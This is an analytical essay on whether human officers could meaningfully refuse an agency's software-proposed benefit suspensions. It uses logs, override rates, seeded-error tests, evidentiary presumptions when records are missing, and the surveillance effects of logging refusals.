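Evidence gets a higher grade the harder it would be to produce if the oversight were only nominal. Someone can write a manual in an afternoon. A log shows that people clicked, though they may have clicked without thinking. If a case was held and the bank's records then show a payment, an officer must have disagreed and the agency's systems must have carried out her decision. In a test, the reviewer also knows what the right answer was.

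The order applies to evidence that a refusal was possible. Low-grade evidence can be enough to show that it was impossible, and here the staffing plan alone establishes the 24 seconds. A test in June is weaker evidence about a decision in March than its grade suggests, unless the logs show that the work stayed the same.

The agency's manual requires an officer to examine every suspension individually. The logs for 3 March show that the officers opened 70 files, for an average of four minutes each, and spent about 15 seconds on each of the other 1,730 cases. The woman's case was on screen for 11 seconds, and nobody opened her file.

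For behaviour, the reviewer takes the 60 working days before the complaint:

| | Cases | Held | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File opened | 4,200 | 1,050 | 25% |
| File not opened | 103,800 | 30 | 0.03% |
| All | 108,000 | 1,080 | 1% |

By the formula for override rates, an overall rate of 1 percent means that officers corrected at most a fifth of the errors if 5 percent of the software's proposals were wrong. The split is more informative. The bank's records show that all 1,080 payments went out the next day, which is good evidence that officers had the authority to refuse and a button that worked. They used it often when they had read a file and almost never when they hadn't. (The 25 percent is not an estimate of the software's error rate, because officers probably opened the files that looked odd.)

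In June the reviewer has 60 seeded errors placed in the normal queue, each with a document in the file that contradicts the summary. The officers open ten of these files and hold nine of the cases, or 15 percent. With only 60 seeds, the true rate at which they hold such cases could be anywhere from about 7 to 27 percent. The rate is probably lower for ordinary errors, since the officers opened one in six seeded files but only about one in 26 files on 3 March. The seeds may have looked suspicious, or the officers may have expected a test. In a second batch of 60 seeds, the officers get five minutes per case and hold 54. Their logs from other weeks in June look like those from March, so lack of time very likely explains the March results as well.

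### The reason for the suspension

The four tests of final rationale are easier to apply here than in court cases with several stated reasons. No officer had recorded a doubt about the woman's claim before the software proposed the suspension. Without the proposal, her file gave no ground for suspension, because the letter explained the deposit. The reviewer finds that the software didn't select 40 other claimants who received a similar deposit that month, and the agency paid them all. The agency's letter to the woman repeats the software's phrase "unexplained deposit". The software's output was therefore the final rationale.

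The answer can differ for another person in the same queue. On the same morning, an officer spent six minutes on the file of a man with a similar deposit, found a payslip from an employer he hadn't declared, and recorded it before she clicked "Approve". If the agency suspends people for undeclared wages whether or not the software selects them, the software's output was advisory in his case.

### Shown, not shown or disproved

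An effective refusal is *shown* if there is evidence that one named person met all five conditions before the last reversible point, and that evidence includes more than policy documents and logs. It is *disproved* if the evidence establishes that everyone who might have refused failed at least one condition. In all other cases, it is *not shown*.

In the woman's case, the reviewer concludes that neither the team leader nor the officers could have effectively refused. The team leader had no information, and the officers had no time to find the letter in a case that looked like all the others.

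The officers had time to spend five minutes on only 144 of that day's 1,800 cases. The agency can object that an officer was free to make this file one of the 144. That is true, but it is equally true of every other file, so it can't justify every suspension. The objection would succeed if something had given the officer a reason to choose this file.

Other facts would have changed the finding too:

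| If this had been different | Finding for the woman |
|---|---|
| The screen had shown "letter received 17 February" | Shown: an officer had a reason to open the file and enough time to read it |
| The software had proposed 100 suspensions a day, leaving over seven minutes per case | Shown, given the held cases that led to payments |
| The agency had lost its logs and the software's summaries | Not shown: an officer may have opened her file, or had a reason to |
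| "Hold" had sent cases to a mailbox that nobody opened before 17:00 | Disproved, however much time the officers had |

With 100 suspensions a day, an officer could have refused, but the agency's oversight would still be nominal if officers kept holding only 15 percent of the seeded errors. Without the logs, the reviewer could not say what happened in the woman's case, but could still reject the agency's claim that officers examine every suspension, because there were too many cases for the officers on the rota to examine.

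The simplest improvement may be for the agency to pay unanswered cases by default. The officers could then read 144 files properly, and the other 1,656 people would get their money. The agency would lose some money to people who weren't entitled to it, and would probably press the officers to work faster, so the reviewer would have to check again how hard it is for an officer to refuse.

### When the records are gone

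Now suppose the agency deleted its logs in September, after six months, and the rota has also disappeared. The woman goes to court in October. The agency produces its manual and the letter that says an officer examined her case. Who wins depends on how the court treats a finding of "not shown".

Under the ordinary rule, the woman has to prove her claim. This protects an organisation from accusations based on suspicion, and it protects an officer who did read the file from being found negligent because a server failed. It is the right rule when the result is a punishment. But in a dispute like this one, the agency held all the evidence, and the rule lets it benefit from keeping less.

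Under a rebuttable presumption, the claimant proves a few facts that she can obtain, and the other side must then disprove the rest. Germany's Federal Court of Justice does this for credit scores. Bauer notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, contains presumptions of defect and causation, including one for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The directive covers defective products, so it would probably not help a woman whose benefit was suspended, but a court could reason in the same way. She would show that software had proposed the suspension and that the agency had carried it out the same day. An honest agency that had lost its logs could still win by producing the bank's records of held cases,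 or an email in which the officer mentioned her file.

The presumption can be wrong, as it can with credit scores. A suspension on the same day as the software's proposal is also consistent with the case of the man whose payslip an officer found.

The third rule, from LUMINA-30, treats missing records as meaning there was no effective refusal. It is the easiest rule to apply and gives an organisation the clearest reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. It is also the most likely to produce a wrong finding about what happened. A Patriot operator who correctly decides not to veto a shot would fail it, because she leaves no record.

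The rule works better as a limit on what an organisation may claim. An agency without records shouldn't be able to tell the woman, or an auditor, that an officer examined her case. It could reasonably be required to decide the case again, giving a person five minutes to do it. If the finding against the agency was mistaken, it would lose only those five minutes. For compensation, the presumption seems fairer because the agency gets a chance to answer. The case for the absence rule is strongest before a system goes into use, particularly if nobody can undo the system's final action, because nobody has been harmed yet and the operator can still create the missing evidence by running a test.

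### What logging does to the people it records

All three rules make logs more valuable, but a log of refusals also tracks the employees who refuse. Staff in Polish job centres already feared repercussions if someone later questioned a change. An agency that logs each "Hold" with a name and a time can rank its officers by how often they disagree with the software. An officer who knows this may refuse less often, because the log meant to prove she could refuse would also make refusing riskier for her.

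Logs can also lead a reviewer to blame the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures of designers or organisations. The log for 3 March names the officer who approved the woman's suspension after 11 seconds, which looks like carelessness when read alone. A reviewer should therefore always put the day's workload next to the officer's name. In this case, whoever assigned two people to 1,800 cases set that workload.

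If the agency required a written reason for every case, at 30 seconds each, the notes would take 15 hours a day, three more than the two officers have. The officers would paste in the software's summary, which would make the review worse even though the file looked better. Requiring notes only on held cases would take nine minutes a day at the current rate, but it would bring back the immigration official's problem.

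Automatic logs record which files an officer opened without adding to her paperwork, but they still keep her under surveillance. To limit this, the agency could log approvals and holds in the same way, replace names with codes, and let an outside body such as the audit office keep the key. Managers would see totals for the unit but not for each officer, and a reviewer investigating a complaint could still find out who handled the case. A team leader couldn't easily spot an officer who approves everything, but seeded errors would reveal that someone does, and the audit office could then tell the team leader which officer needs training.
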